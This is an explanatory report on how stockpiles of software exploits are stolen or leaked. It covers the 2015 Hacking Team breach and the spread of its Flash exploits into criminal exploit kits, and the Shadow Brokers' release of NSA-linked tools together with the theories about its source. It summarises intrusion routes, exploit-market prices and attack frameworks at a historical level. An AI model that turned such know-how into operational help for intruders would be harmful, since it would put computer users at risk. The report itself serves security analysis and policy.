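# Theft and Leaking of Vulnerability Stockpiles: Hacking Team, the Shadow Brokers, Vault 7 and Frontier AI Developers

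## What is a vulnerability stockpile, and how can one be lost?

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that researchers trace to the US National Security Agency (NSA), including code for breaking into Windows computers through a flaw the agency had used. Within weeks, ransomware called WannaCry was spreading through the same flaw and locking computers in English hospitals. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and similar services in England, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017).

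The NSA had kept that flaw in a vulnerability stockpile, which is a store of unpublished vulnerabilities or exploits kept for use or sale. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make it do what its owner did not allow, and an exploit is code or a procedure that uses one. Intelligence agencies and the companies that supply them hold stockpiles. People who want flaws fixed hold something similar, a disclosure backlog of vulnerability reports that stay unpublished until a fix is ready, and it too contains ways into other people's computers.

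The best public account of a stockpile's contents comes from Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the US research organisation RAND. They obtained the records of an anonymous group, which they call BUSBY, that writes exploits used by governments. The records ran from 2002 to 2016 and covered 207 exploits, not counting 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share. The exploits worked against the products of 64 vendors, and 55 of them targeted Microsoft. Three analysts went through the code and its documentation in a week, which suggests how compact such a stockpile is.

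*Some notes on the RAND 0day report* (Errata Security, 2017) praised the study but called "stockpile" a biased term that activists favour, since the dictionary meaning is a large stock held in reserve against a shortage. The objection has some merit. BUSBY's 207 exploits come to about fifteen a year, and another group told Ablon and Bogart that half of its finished exploits go unused, kept in case a customer asks for them. The term is still in use, though, and it need not imply a large collection.

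### From a flaw to a foothold

Programmers leave 3 to 20 bugs in every thousand lines of code, according to estimates that Ablon and Bogart cite, and thorough review removes most of them. Only some of the remaining bugs weaken security, and only some of those are useful to an attacker. For example, a program may have the classic flaw of writing past the end of the memory it has reserved for a piece of data, but an outsider may have no way to trigger it.

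Someone who finds a promising flaw usually writes a proof of concept first, a small demonstration that the flaw gives an attacker some control, typically on one version of the program. A traditional test is to make the target machine open its calculator. A working exploit takes more effort because it has to succeed on every version and configuration the target might be running. Some developers test each combination about a thousand times. BUSBY's researchers took a median of 22 days to get from a flaw that looked worth pursuing to a finished exploit, with times ranging from one day to 955. Fourteen percent of the entries never got past the proof of concept.

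An exploit provides access, often only briefly. To keep control of the machine, the attacker then installs an implant, software that stays behind and carries out the attacker's tasks. For example, an exploit might turn an ordinary user's rights into an administrator's, and the implant would use those rights to survive a restart or copy files. Implants are hard to maintain, and one that crashes the target can ruin a sensitive operation. One estimate in Ablon and Bogart's study put the price of an implant at a million dollars.

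### Why a patch does not end the danger

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has had no time to fix. The name refers to the number of days the maker has known about it. Ablon and Bogart use a slightly different definition, which includes any vulnerability without a public fix. Under either definition, users have no update to install.

An n-day is a vulnerability that is already public or patched by the maker but remains open on machines that have not been updated. The vast majority of cyber operations use n-days, according to Ablon and Bogart. Attackers need zero-days mainly for targets that keep their systems patched.

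NHS Digital, the technology body for the health service in England, sent critical alerts in March and April 2017 telling organisations to patch, but it had no power to make them do so. The National Audit Office found that every NHS organisation WannaCry infected in May had Windows systems that were unpatched or too old for Microsoft to support. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which Microsoft was still issuing fixes.

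Some machines can never be patched because the makers of their products have stopped issuing updates, and thirteen of BUSBY's exploits worked on such products. Another 21 still worked on older versions of programs after a rewrite had removed the flaw from the current version, though no one had publicly identified it as a security problem.

### Who keeps unpublished flaws

Intelligence agencies stockpile vulnerabilities for their own use. The White House has defended the practice as a way to preserve some capability against highly skilled opponents whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered. US agencies submit newly discovered flaws to an interagency review, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which weighs whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret for a time. To break into computers, an agency also needs exploits, implants and instructions for the staff who operate them. The first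 samples that the Shadow Brokers posted, in August 2016, included scripts and instructions for getting through firewalls, The Conversation reported that month.

Companies that sell exploits keep a stock of them for customers. Some write their own, while exploit brokers buy from others and resell, usually to governments. Ablon and Bogart heard in 2017 that roughly two dozen companies were selling to the United States and its allies, often with only three or four customers each. Their stock resembles an agency's because buyers pay for reliability. A finished exploit often comes with documentation of the bandwidth it needs and the log entries it leaves for the operator to clean up. Some agencies also limit how many vulnerabilities they retain for a given system, and pay a developer to hold further exploits until they want them. A private company may therefore store some of the exploits available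 to a government.

Defenders hold flaws to get them fixed. They include software makers, independent researchers and the firms that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports. Frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general AI models, have joined them as their models have begun to find flaws in bulk. Most defenders follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker privately and publish only after a fix or a deadline, often 90 days. Before that, somebody has to triage the reports, checking whether each flaw is real and how serious it is. A typical entry in the backlog of flaws awaiting triage or a fix is a written report, perhaps with a proof of concept.

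There are exceptions. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' software, builds fully working exploits to learn how serious a flaw is, so its files would resemble an exploit seller's. Some firms also sell subscriptions that tell customers about flaws before the public hears of them, which gives every subscriber information worth stealing.

These differences determine how much work a thief still has to do. A thief who gets a written note knows where to look, but still has to confirm the flaw and build something that works. A proof of concept confirms the flaw. A finished exploit with a manual needs only an operator, and a full toolkit also includes the implants. How much this matters depends on who the thief is. Ablon and Bogart's study gives estimates of between 300 and 3,000 top-tier researchers, people who could write a reliable exploit against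 a hard target. A state that employs a few dozen of them could do a great deal with the notes alone, whereas a criminal gang might get nowhere without a finished exploit.

Notes can also understate how serious a flaw is. One public database listed a vulnerability as a way to crash a program, while BUSBY was privately using it to gain higher privileges on the machine. A thief with better engineers than the victim may find a more serious use for a flaw than the author of the stolen report did.

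### Four ways out of the building

The obvious danger is an outside intruder. In 2015 someone using the name Phineas Fisher broke into Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance tools to governments, and took its data and source code. According to Ablon and Bogart, the intruder got in with his own zero-day.

An insider already has authorised access and takes or misuses what it opens. A clear recent example is Peter Williams, an executive at Trenchant, a cybersecurity unit of the US defence company L3Harris. The trade publication CyberScoop reports that he was sentenced to more than seven years in prison for selling eight exploits, or parts of exploits, to a Russian broker. He took them over three years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days*, and the broker also paid him for follow-on support, which a stolen file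 alone cannot provide.

A store can also leak through people the owner chose to share it with. The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015), which set out earlier rules for the American review, covered flaws found by government staff or contractors as well as flaws passed on by companies or foreign allies. Those outside sources may still have a copy of the flaw, and they at least know about it. Exploit sellers face a similar risk from the people they sell to. One research team told Ablon and Bogart about brokers who had resold its exploits to several parties, and about one who had passed an exploit to his own partners. Licences may forbid this, but the seller has no practical way to enforce them. In the Williams case, an insider took Trenchant's exploits, so the government customers who relied on those exploits lost them through a contractor.

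The remaining route is capture in use, which means obtaining an exploit by observing it at work, without entering its owner's systems. An exploit has to reach the target machine to do anything, so a victim who records the network traffic may end up with a copy. In May 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group it calls Buckeye, also known as APT3, had used versions of NSA-linked tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Dark Reading's *How a Chinese Nation-State Group Reverse-Engineered NSA Attack Tools* gave the best-known explanation, that the group had apparently obtained the tools by observing an American attack on its own systems.

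Symantec itself said that how Buckeye got the tools "remains unknown" and offered capture from network traffic only as a possibility, according to CyberScoop's *Chinese hackers found and repurposed elite NSA-linked tools*. Bruce Schneier (2019), in *Leaked NSA Hacking Tools*, asked whether China and Russia had each stolen the same tools or one had taken them from the other, and doubted that anyone knew. Capture explains why the group had its own version of the tools, but a partial theft could too.

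If capture is the right explanation, storing the tools more securely at the NSA would have made no difference, because the agency exposed them through use. Using one tool can also reveal something about others. Two other NSA-linked exploits in the Shadow Brokers' April 2017 release relied on one of the same vulnerabilities as Buckeye's tool, so a group that understood that vulnerability already knew one of the flaws behind exploits it had never seen. A defender's backlog is much safer in this respect because nobody is using its contents to attack an adversary's network.

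### Secret theft and public leaking

The consequences of a loss depend heavily on whether the thief keeps it secret. If so, only the thief gains the advantage. The software maker has no reason to write a patch, so if the vulnerability is still a zero-day, even users who patch carefully are unprotected. The owner may also go on using exploits that an opponent has studied and can now recognise. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Chinese intelligence repurposed NSA tools to attack private companies* (2019), Buckeye's attacks with the repurposed tools on private companies in Asia and Europe went undetected for two years.

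A public leak gives the same material to everyone at once. The maker can write a fix and security companies can look for traces of past attacks, but people who could never have found the flaw or built the exploit themselves can also use the material. After the first Shadow Brokers release in 2016, The Conversation warned that actors with less money and skill could now break into high-value targets. Once leaked, the flaw is on its way to becoming an n-day, and the damage falls mostly on those who are slow to update, as the hospitals were.

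Either a leak or a secret theft can be the worse outcome. A leak tends to do more visible harm to more people, while a secret theft can give a hostile state years of access to a few very important targets. The same tools can also be both secretly obtained and publicly leaked. Buckeye was quietly using its versions in 2016, and by spring 2017 anyone could download the originals. An owner who discovers a theft before the tools are published can still choose to warn the software's maker, but this means giving up the exploit for good.

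The first question about any loss is what the thief took, since eight finished exploits can be worth more than hundreds of unverified notes. How the material got out matters mainly for prevention, because a firewall does not stop an employee who has a password. It also matters how soon the owner knew, because nobody can warn a software maker about a theft they have not noticed. Another question is whether fixes existed and had reached the affected machines by the time of the first attacks. The hardest question is usually who used the material. An attack with a known exploit does not prove that the attacker had the stolen copy, because the attacker may have found the same flaw independently (known as rediscovery), captured the exploit in use, or downloaded it after somebody else published it.

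## How did Hacking Team lose its exploits in 2015, and who used them?

Hacking Team, a company in Milan, began as a security consultancy and was becoming a surveillance business by 2009. Its main product, Remote Control System, was spyware that police forces and intelligence agencies could secretly install on a computer or phone. On 5 July 2015 Phineas Fisher took over the company's Twitter account and used it to publish about 400 gigabytes of internal files. Ten days later nobody had independently verified the files, according to EDRi's *Surveillance technology company Hacking Team hacked* (2015), but few experts doubted them.

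The files included client lists. Privacy International (2015), a British campaign group, reported 35 customer countries on 6 July, and its *Eight things we know so far from the Hacking Team hack* raised the figure to at least 45 later that week. The customers included Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Sudan. The Independent reported that one list marked Sudan's intelligence service as "not officially supported". Researchers had already documented governments using the spyware against journalists, dissidents and activists, and Fisher cited these abuses as the reason for the attack.

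### Six weeks inside the network

In 2014 Fisher had broken into Gamma International, a competitor that sold spyware called FinFisher, so Hacking Team had a year's warning that somebody was targeting firms like it. Fisher published a guide to the Hacking Team break-in in April 2016, and Motherboard (2016) summarised it. According to the guide, Fisher used a zero-day to get into the internal network, copied emails, gained administrator rights over the main Windows network and then spied on the system administrators, whose accounts had access to nearly everything else. Fisher recorded one administrator's keystrokes to get the passwords for the separate network that held the source code. Fisher said the break-in took about 100 hours of work over six weeks. Motherboard could not check the guide, because neither the company nor the Italian authorities had disclosed anything about the attack.

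According to Motherboard's *Hacking Team Hacker Phineas Fisher Has Gotten Away With It* (2018), which takes its dates from sealed court documents, Fisher got in on 22 May 2015. On 6 June Fisher broke into the computers of both system administrators and copied 290 gigabytes, most of the data eventually stolen. The development network should have been harder to reach, but the administrators had linked it to the sales network so that they could manage it without walking to another floor. Fisher used that link on 21 June, took the source code on 4 July and published everything soon afterwards.

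Investigators traced the break-in to an out-of-date firewall and virtual private network, which lets staff connect from outside. The company had installed a newer firewall but left the old one running. One former employee said this was for a single remaining user. This account fits Fisher's guide if the zero-day was a flaw in the old equipment, and CCDCOE's *The Hacking Team Hack (2015)*, a summary by a NATO-accredited research centre, places the flaw in an "embedded device" on the network. The flaw Fisher used still had no patch in April 2016. If the guide is accurate, disconnecting the old firewall would have kept Fisher out, while updating it might not have.

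The rest of the company's security was no better than that of many small businesses. Daniele Milan, the operations manager, told investigators that nobody was responsible for updating software and that the company did not want security measures to slow down its developers. Researchers found weak and reused passwords in the files, though Dark Reading's *Hacking Team 0-Day Shows Widespread Dangers Of All Offense, No Defense* left open whether these had helped the intruder. A former employee said that one administrator was playing World of Warcraft and missed the intrusion for weeks. As a result, Hacking Team could not warn Adobe or Microsoft before the exploits became public.

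The company's chief executive, David Vincenzetti, blamed insiders and pressed charges against a group of former employees. The judge in Milan called his theory "completely groundless". She also found that the day after the attack, someone inside Hacking Team had connected to the network of one accused man's new company in a clumsy attempt to plant evidence. She closed the case in July 2018 without identifying Fisher. Nobody has established whether Fisher is one person or several.

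### What the company had bought

The archive contained zero-day exploits for three flaws in Adobe Flash Player, a browser plug-in that most computers had at the time, and for two in a Windows component that handles fonts. It also contained source code for the spyware and for an implant that hides in a computer's firmware, the software on a motherboard chip that runs before Windows starts.

The Flash and Windows flaws complemented each other. A browser runs web content inside a sandbox, which limits what the content can do to the rest of the machine, so an attacker who gets in through Flash may be stuck there. The font driver works deep inside Windows, and Microsoft (2015) warned that someone who could already run a program on the machine could use one of the driver's flaws to take complete control.

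*Hacking Team* (Tsyrklevich, 2015) uses the leaked emails to trace how the company acquired its exploits. Many sellers would deal only with governments, so Hacking Team, a private company, had to rely on small suppliers. Established firms offered it exploits, but many were old or overpriced. VUPEN, a well-known seller, told Hacking Team that good exploits cost about $100,000 each and were not worth selling to its customers for $50,000.

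Hacking Team's most useful supplier was Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer who provided four Flash exploits for a total of $124,000. The company bought one in October 2013 for $45,000, another in January 2014 for $40,000 and a third in April 2015 for $39,000. Adobe patched the flaw behind the third within a month, so Toropov sent a free replacement on 13 May 2015, nine days before Fisher broke in.

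Buying exploits was much like buying any other technical product. Hacking Team had three days to test the first exploit. It paid a little under half the price up front and the rest over the following two months, on condition that Adobe had not fixed the flaw. Toropov charged roughly three times as much for an exclusive sale. Tsyrklevich inferred from the low non-exclusive price that Toropov was probably selling the same exploits to other buyers, who would then also have had at least some of Hacking Team's stock.

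Hacking Team worried that the exploits it had bought for $45,000 and $40,000 were so alike that a patch for one might prompt Adobe to fix the other. Toropov assured the company that Adobe never looked for similar bugs, and in this case he was right. Adobe fixed the flaw behind the $45,000 exploit in April 2015 but did not find the similar one until the leak.

Some of Hacking Team's other purchases went badly. The company paid $80,500 for an Adobe Reader exploit through Netragard, an American broker, then found that it did not work on 64-bit Windows 8.1. The seller had never promised that it would, and the developer wanted another $30,000 to add support. Hacking Team also appears to have bought a fake Microsoft Office exploit from another contact. It paid an Italian researcher €3,500 a month to look for browser crashes, and its engineers spent months trying and failing to turn two of his more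 promising finds into exploits.

Tsyrklevich cautions that sellers have reason to ask for a lot and that many exploits on offer never sell, but these prices still show where Hacking Team stood in the market. It turned down a pair of exploits for Adobe Reader and Windows at about $200,000, and it could not afford exclusive iPhone exploits, which could cost more than a million dollars. Its stock was "government-grade" in the sense that governments used it, but the richest agencies were buying better exploits elsewhere.

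The emails also exposed information about vulnerability stockpiles that had not themselves been breached. One broker, Vulnerabilities Brokerage International, encrypted the catalogues it sent to customers, but Hacking Team's staff often forwarded them unencrypted. Most entries were too vague to help anyone find the flaw, since a browser, for example, can have millions of lines of code. Others named programs so small that Tsyrklevich thought a competent reviewer could look for the flaw. One of these entries offered a way into the remote login service of the Solaris operating system.

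### From archive to exploit kit

The leaked exploits reached ordinary victims most quickly through exploit kits, packages that criminals place behind web pages to attack visitors' browsers, usually through an out-of-date plug-in. The Flash plug-in was therefore an ideal target, and the leaked exploit for it came with instructions. Jean Taggart, a researcher at the security company Malwarebytes, credited the speed partly to Hacking Team's "helpful readme files", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#BlackHat*.

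The $40,000 exploit spread first. The security company F-Secure reported in *Hacking Team 0-day Flash Wave with Exploit Kits* (Patricia, 2015) that Flash attacks on its users began to climb on 6 July, the day after the stolen files were published, and named six exploit kits that had added the exploit. Adobe warned its users on 7 July and patched the flaw on 8 July in an update that fixed 36 flaws, according to *Adobe Patches 36 Flaws, Including a Zero-Day, in Flash Player* (Kerner, 2015). The attacks began to decline about two days after the patch.

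Late on Friday 10 July, researchers searching the same archive found the flaw behind Toropov's free replacement. Adobe had no patch yet, and by the next morning the Angler kit was using the flaw, according to Malwarebytes' *Another Hacking Team Flash Player 0day Uncovered (UPDATED)* (2015). F-Secure saw attacks jump again that weekend, just after people had started installing the previous update. Threatpost's *Microsoft Patches Hacking Team Windows Kernel Zero Day* dates the remaining Flash patches and the first font-driver patch to 14 July. The other font-driver flaw took longer to patch, and Trend Micro's advisory on it, *(MS15-078) Vulnerability in Microsoft Font Driver Could Allow Remote Code Execution (3079904)* (2015), is dated 29 July.

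| Date (July 2015) | Days after publication | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Fisher publishes the archive |
| 6 | 1 | Flash attacks start to rise |
| 7 | 2 | Adobe issues its warning; the $40,000 exploit appears in Metasploit, a free toolkit for security testers |
| 8 | 3 | Adobe patches the flaw behind the $40,000 exploit |
| 11 | 6 | Angler uses the free replacement |
| 13 | 8 | Neutrino uses it |
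| 14 | 9 | RIG uses it; Adobe patches the remaining two Flash flaws and Microsoft the first font-driver flaw |
| 15 | 10 | Magnitude uses it |

Users who installed every update on the day it came out were exposed to the $40,000 exploit for about two days and to the free one for about three. Everyone else was exposed for longer, and Magnitude's operators evidently thought it was still worth adding an exploit for a flaw that Adobe had patched the day before. Among the exploit kits, Nuclear and Magnitude installed ransomware, Angler a password stealer, Neutrino a program that routed other people's traffic through the victim's machine, and HanJuan ad-fraud software. SecurityWeek reported that Angler also installed Cryptowall ransomware.

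Hacking Team, which had sold to governments, protected its exploits about as well as a small business protects its accounts. Less than a week after the exploits were published, several competing criminal operations were using them without having paid for the research.

### Espionage groups used the leak too

Government-backed hackers are usually better supplied with exploits than criminals, but several groups used the leaked ones anyway. SecurityWeek reported that Wekby, also known as APT18, a group researchers believe to be Chinese, sent emails titled "Important: Flash update" while Adobe was preparing its patch. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found another group using the same flaw in emails to a US government target on 8 July. The attackers' file shared function names, variable names and log messages with Hacking Team's, which rules out the possibility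 that they had found the same flaw independently.

Darkhotel, a spying group that had infiltrated hotel Wi-Fi networks to target company executives, also got the exploit for free from the leak and began using it straight away. According to Help Net Security's *Darkhotel spying crew boosts attacks with Hacking Team exploit*, the security company Kaspersky estimated that the group had already used up half a dozen or more Flash zero-days in a few years, at considerable cost. On 14 July, the day Adobe patched the remaining Flash flaws, the security company FireEye found attackers using one of them against organisations in Japan, SecurityWeek reported.

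Some of these groups appear to have had a common supplier. Moran and Koehl (2015), in *The Italian Connection*, studied the $40,000 exploit and its free replacement. They concluded that somebody had built at least two tools for generating attack files from these exploits and shared them among several operators, who they believe were in China. They called the unknown supplier a "digital quartermaster". The exploits were still in use a month after the patches. Desai (2015), in *Chinese Cyber Espionage APT Group Leveraging Recently Leaked Hacking Team Exploits*, described an attack on a financial services firm on 14 August.

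A Trend Micro post listed in Trend Micro's *The Hacking Team Leak, Zero-Days, Patches, and More Zero-Days [updated]* tied the flaw behind the $40,000 exploit to attacks in Korea and Japan on 1 July, four days before Fisher published anything. The attacker could have been a Hacking Team customer, another of Toropov's buyers, or somebody who had found the flaw independently. Fisher had been inside the network since May, but nothing in the Italian investigation points to an earlier sale or leak of the files.

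### Did publication make people safer?

Fisher expressed no regret, telling Motherboard in 2018 that "the threat is all the government hacking tools that are still secret." The argument has some merit. Hacking Team had held the $40,000 exploit for eighteen months without Adobe knowing about the flaw, and a patch was available three days after publication. The exploit then lost most of its value for everyone who had it, including governments that had been using it against dissidents.

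The leaked exploits harmed a different and much larger group of people. Kymberlee Price of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd told eWEEK's *Hacking Team Leak Could Lead to Policies Curtailing Security Research* that attackers had been using the exploits "in a limited fashion" before the leak and were now using them extensively. The same article cited research in which attacks sometimes rose by a factor of 100,000 after an exploit for popular software became public. Fisher's defence works for leaking the client lists and emails, which exposed the company's business, but it is weaker for the exploits, because a private message to Adobe and Microsoft before 5 July could have got the flaws fixed without the exploits ending up in exploit kits.

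### What survived the patches

The exploits lost value as people updated their software, but the implants and spyware did not depend on any one flaw, so patching did not stop them from working. In 2017 F-Secure reported that an espionage group it called Callisto had sent targets emails carrying spyware from the leak. By 2018, according to Motherboard, government hackers and criminals had used some of Hacking Team's source code.

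The firmware implant took longer to turn up. On 5 October 2020 Kaspersky (2020) announced that it had found a modified version on victims' machines, as part of a spying toolkit called MosaicRegressor. Because the implant sits on the motherboard, it survives a reinstalled operating system or a new hard drive. Each time the computer started, the implant put a file named IntelUpdate.exe into the Windows startup folder, and that file fetched the rest of the spyware. The code had been public for five years, but Kaspersky had seen no earlier evidence of its use, according to the company's *Malware delivery through UEFI bootkit with MosaicRegressor*.

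Kaspersky thought the leak had probably let the attackers build the implant with little development effort and less risk of exposure, presumably because it is hard to tell who is using code that anyone can download. Its researchers could not establish how the attackers had installed the implant on the machines. Security Affairs' *Second-ever UEFI rootkit used in North Korea-themed attacks* attributed the campaign to a China-linked group targeting organisations with an interest in North Korea, but Kaspersky described the attackers as unknown.

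Although nearly everything Hacking Team had was leaked, the company was still trading when Fisher published the guide in 2016. A new owner took over the business and formed Memento Labs in 2019 (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2025, *Memento Labs' alleged spyware use in Belarus and Russia*). In October 2025 Kaspersky (2025) linked Memento to an espionage campaign that had used a zero-day in Google's Chrome browser. Memento's spyware, Dante, had turned up in attacks on organisations in Russia and Belarus, but Kaspersky could not determine who had ordered them (The Record, *Italian-made spyware spotted in breaches of Russian, Belarusian systems*). Memento's chief executive, Paolo Lezzi, confirmed to TechCrunch that one of the company's government customers had been caught using its spyware. Dante is Memento's own product, so its use does not count as harm from the 2015 leak.

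## How did the NSA's hacking tools reach the Shadow Brokers and the public?

Ten years after the Shadow Brokers' first post, nobody has publicly established who the group's members are or how they got the NSA's files, and US prosecutors have not publicly charged anyone with the leak. The Hacking Team break-in is better documented, because Phineas Fisher published a guide to it and Italian investigators traced much of the route.

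The tools came from Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA unit that breaks into foreign networks. In November 2017, fifteen months into the investigation, officials still could not say whether an outsider had hacked the agency, an insider had leaked the files, or both, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*.

### From a free sample to a subscription

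On 13 August 2016 the Shadow Brokers used a new Twitter account to announce an auction of "cyber weapons" stolen from the Equation Group. Kaspersky had coined that name in 2015 for a highly skilled group of hackers, citing their "love for encryption algorithms" in its *Equation Group Questions and Answers*. Researchers widely believe the group is the NSA's Tailored Access Operations unit (TAO). The Shadow Brokers posted two encrypted archives and gave away the password to one of them as proof.

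The free archive held nearly 300 megabytes of firewall exploits, tools and scripts, according to Kaspersky's *Rare implementation of RC5/RC6 in ‘ShadowBrokers’ dump connects them to Equation malware*. The newest file in the archive dated from October 2013. A firewall sits between an organisation's network and the internet, so an attacker who controls it may be able to access the traffic passing through. The exploits worked against products from companies including Cisco and Fortinet, which wrote patches only after the release.

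The group wanted one million bitcoin for the other archive, about a fifteenth of all the bitcoin in circulation. Kaspersky called the price "optimistic at best, if not ridiculous". On 31 October the group published a list of servers that it said the Equation Group had compromised. On 8 January 2017 it posted a directory listing of files it had not yet released. Itkin and Cohen (2021) note in *The Story of Jian*, a study for the security company Check Point, that the listing clearly indicated the group had the NSA's main Windows tools. The agency would have recognised the names, so it had about three months' notice of what might come out next.

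On 8 April 2017 the group gave away the password to the archive it had been trying to sell, which suggests that nobody had met the price. The archive contained mostly tools for attacking Unix-family operating systems, such as Linux and Solaris, which run many servers. The group addressed the accompanying post, "Don't Forget Your Base", to President Trump and said it was partly a response to his missile strike on a Syrian airfield.

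The release of 14 April was the most damaging. It contained exploits for Windows and the software that NSA operators used to run them. An operator could launch an exploit such as EternalBlue or EternalRomance from a framework called FuzzBunch. The exploit installed DoublePulsar, a small backdoor that loads further software. The operator could then use DanderSpritz, another framework, to explore the machine, avoid antivirus products and move to other computers on the same network. Some DanderSpritz modules needed full control of the machine, so the framework came with four more exploits to gain it. The release also included files from an operation against Swift, the messaging system that banks use for international payments.

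Microsoft had patched the flaws behind EternalBlue and several of the other exploits a month earlier. It did not patch the flaw behind EpMo, one of the four DanderSpritz exploits, until 9 May, so working code for a zero-day was public for 25 days. Microsoft appears to have fixed that flaw without giving it a public identifier. Itkin and Cohen believe they were the first to mention EpMo in print, in 2021, although it had been publicly available on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for four years.

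Later in 2017 the Shadow Brokers sold subscriptions to what they called a "monthly dump service". On 16 October they cut the price and mocked the NSA for failing to work out what had happened.

### Were the files really the NSA's?

Kaspersky checked the group's claim by comparing the free archive with Equation Group malware it had collected earlier. Both used RC5 and RC6, two related encryption methods that normally prepare a key by repeatedly adding the hexadecimal number 9E3779B9. The Equation Group's programs subtracted 61C88647 instead, which gives the same result in 32-bit arithmetic. Kaspersky found this version of the code 347 times in the archive and knew of no other malware that used it. It considered forgery on that scale highly unlikely.

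A commenter on Kaspersky's post pointed out that GCC, a widely used compiler (a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run), makes the same substitution automatically because the subtraction takes up less space. The unusual number may therefore reflect the developers' choice of compiler, which is weaker evidence of who they were. Kaspersky's comparison still has some value as evidence because the surrounding code matched too.

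Files that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave to journalists in 2013 provided better evidence that the tools came from the NSA. Biddle (2016), in *The NSA Leak Is Real, Snowden Documents Confirm*, published a previously unpublished draft NSA manual from those files. It covers SECONDDATE, a program that intercepts a target's web requests and redirects the browser to an NSA server, which tries to infect the computer. The manual instructs operators to track their use of SECONDDATE with the string "ace02468bdf13579". The same string appears in 14 files in the Shadow Brokers' free archive, in code for the same program.

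The string is simply the even hexadecimal digits followed by the odd ones, so two people could conceivably have thought of it independently. But a forger would also have had to attach it to SECONDDATE without having seen the manual. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told Biddle that a coincidence was unlikely. The NSA has not publicly confirmed that the tools are its own, but the officials investigating the leak treated them as NSA tools.

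### Tools left on somebody else's computer

Government hackers often attack through intermediate machines, some of which they have broken into, and copy the tools they need onto those machines. A few days after the first release, Snowden suggested that somebody had broken into one of these staging servers. Fortune (2016) reported him saying that intelligence agencies routinely lurk on the machines their rivals use for attacks, and that the United States steals rivals' tools this way. He found it unusual that somebody had published the stolen tools.

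According to Reuters' *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative's 'Mistake'* (2016), NSA officials told investigators that an employee or contractor had left the tools on a remote computer during an operation about three years earlier. Investigators were focusing on the theory that Russian hackers then found them. The person had admitted the mistake soon after making it, but investigators had not ruled out that the person left the tools there deliberately.

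If this account is right, the NSA knew about the exposure for roughly three years and did not warn the makers of the firewalls. It instead tuned its sensors to look for other people using the tools. The sensors did not detect foreign spies or criminals using them against American or allied targets, so the agency felt no obligation to tell the companies. Its silence also let it keep using the tools. Relying on the sensors was risky because they could only detect the tools when someone used them, and the Shadow Brokers may have been storing them.

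The theory fits the first release well. The archive held the kind of material an operator would use in an operation, and its dates match the reported mistake. Schneier (2016), in *Major NSA/Equation Group Leak*, also put the hack in 2013. The later releases are harder to explain because they included PowerPoint presentations and other files that hackers do not use in an operation, as well as material that the thieves seem to have taken at different times. Reuters' sources said that several people might have made similar mistakes, but an operator would have had little reason to copy a slide presentation onto a staging server.

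### An insider, or an insider's house

The Shadow Brokers had three intact "ops disks", TAO's term for its toolkits, which an employee could have carried out on a thumb drive. The group also knew things that the tools alone would not have revealed. In April 2017 Jake Williams, a security consultant, wrote about the group on his company's blog. The group's reply correctly identified him as a former member of TAO, which he had never disclosed, and mentioned technical details of operations he had carried out. Williams concluded that the reply's author was either a well-placed insider or someone who had stolen a lot of operational data.

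The Shadow Brokers' posts were in broken English that looked put on, and their author knew a great deal about American politics. The author may have been an American insider, but foreign intelligence services also employ people who follow American politics. None of the leaked files known by November 2017 were newer than 2013, whereas somebody still working in TAO in 2016 would presumably have had newer ones. The dates better fit an insider who left or lost access in 2013, or an outsider who got in once and could not get back.

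Another possibility is that somebody took the files home and a thief found them there. Harold Martin, a contractor, admitted stealing classified material from the late 1990s until August 2016 and keeping it in his home and car. He had worked for at least seven companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison* (2019). The FBI arrested him two weeks after the first Shadow Brokers post, and his collection included much of what the group had.

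The overlap made Martin an obvious suspect, but the group kept publishing cryptographically signed messages while he was in custody, so somebody else must have had the secret key needed to sign them. Reuters' *NSA contractor sentenced to prison for huge theft of classified U.S. data* (2019) reported that officials never found proof that Martin had shared anything. Investigators also looked at whether somebody had stolen the material from him without his knowledge, which would explain both the overlap and the lack of any sign that he had shared it. No public evidence shows that this happened.

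Nghia Hoang Pho, a TAO developer, kept classified material at his home in Maryland from 2010 until March 2015 and was sentenced to 66 months in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison* quotes an official as saying that Pho had forced the NSA to abandon important initiatives. He appears to be the unnamed NSA worker in press reports from October 2017. The reports cited US intelligence sources and said that Kaspersky's antivirus software had uploaded source code for hacking tools from the worker's computer, and that Russian government hackers had then collected it.

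Reuters' *Kaspersky Lab Admits It Obtained a Suspected NSA Hacking Code* (2017) reported that Kaspersky admitted its software had taken the source code but denied helping the Russian government. The company said the computer's owner had infected it by installing a pirated copy of Microsoft Office. Antivirus programs commonly send suspicious files to their makers for analysis, and these were files that Kaspersky's analysts were looking for. According to DW's *Kaspersky denies aiding Russia* (2017), the company's founder, Eugene Kaspersky, said he ordered the code deleted as soon as his analysts told him about it in 2014. In a later statement, the company said that several other parties might have had access to the infected computer (Kaspersky, 2017).

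Kaspersky had an obvious interest in this version, and the anonymous officials who accused it did not publish their evidence. Even if the officials were right, the connection to the Shadow Brokers would be weak. A thief who copied Pho's files in 2014 or 2015 would probably have found some from after 2013, and none have come out. The Justice Department did not mention Kaspersky or the Shadow Brokers when it announced Pho's sentence.

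### The case for Russia

US officials have long suspected that Russia published the files, but that would not explain how they got out. Russian intelligence could have found the files on a staging server, recruited an insider or broken into a contractor's home computer.

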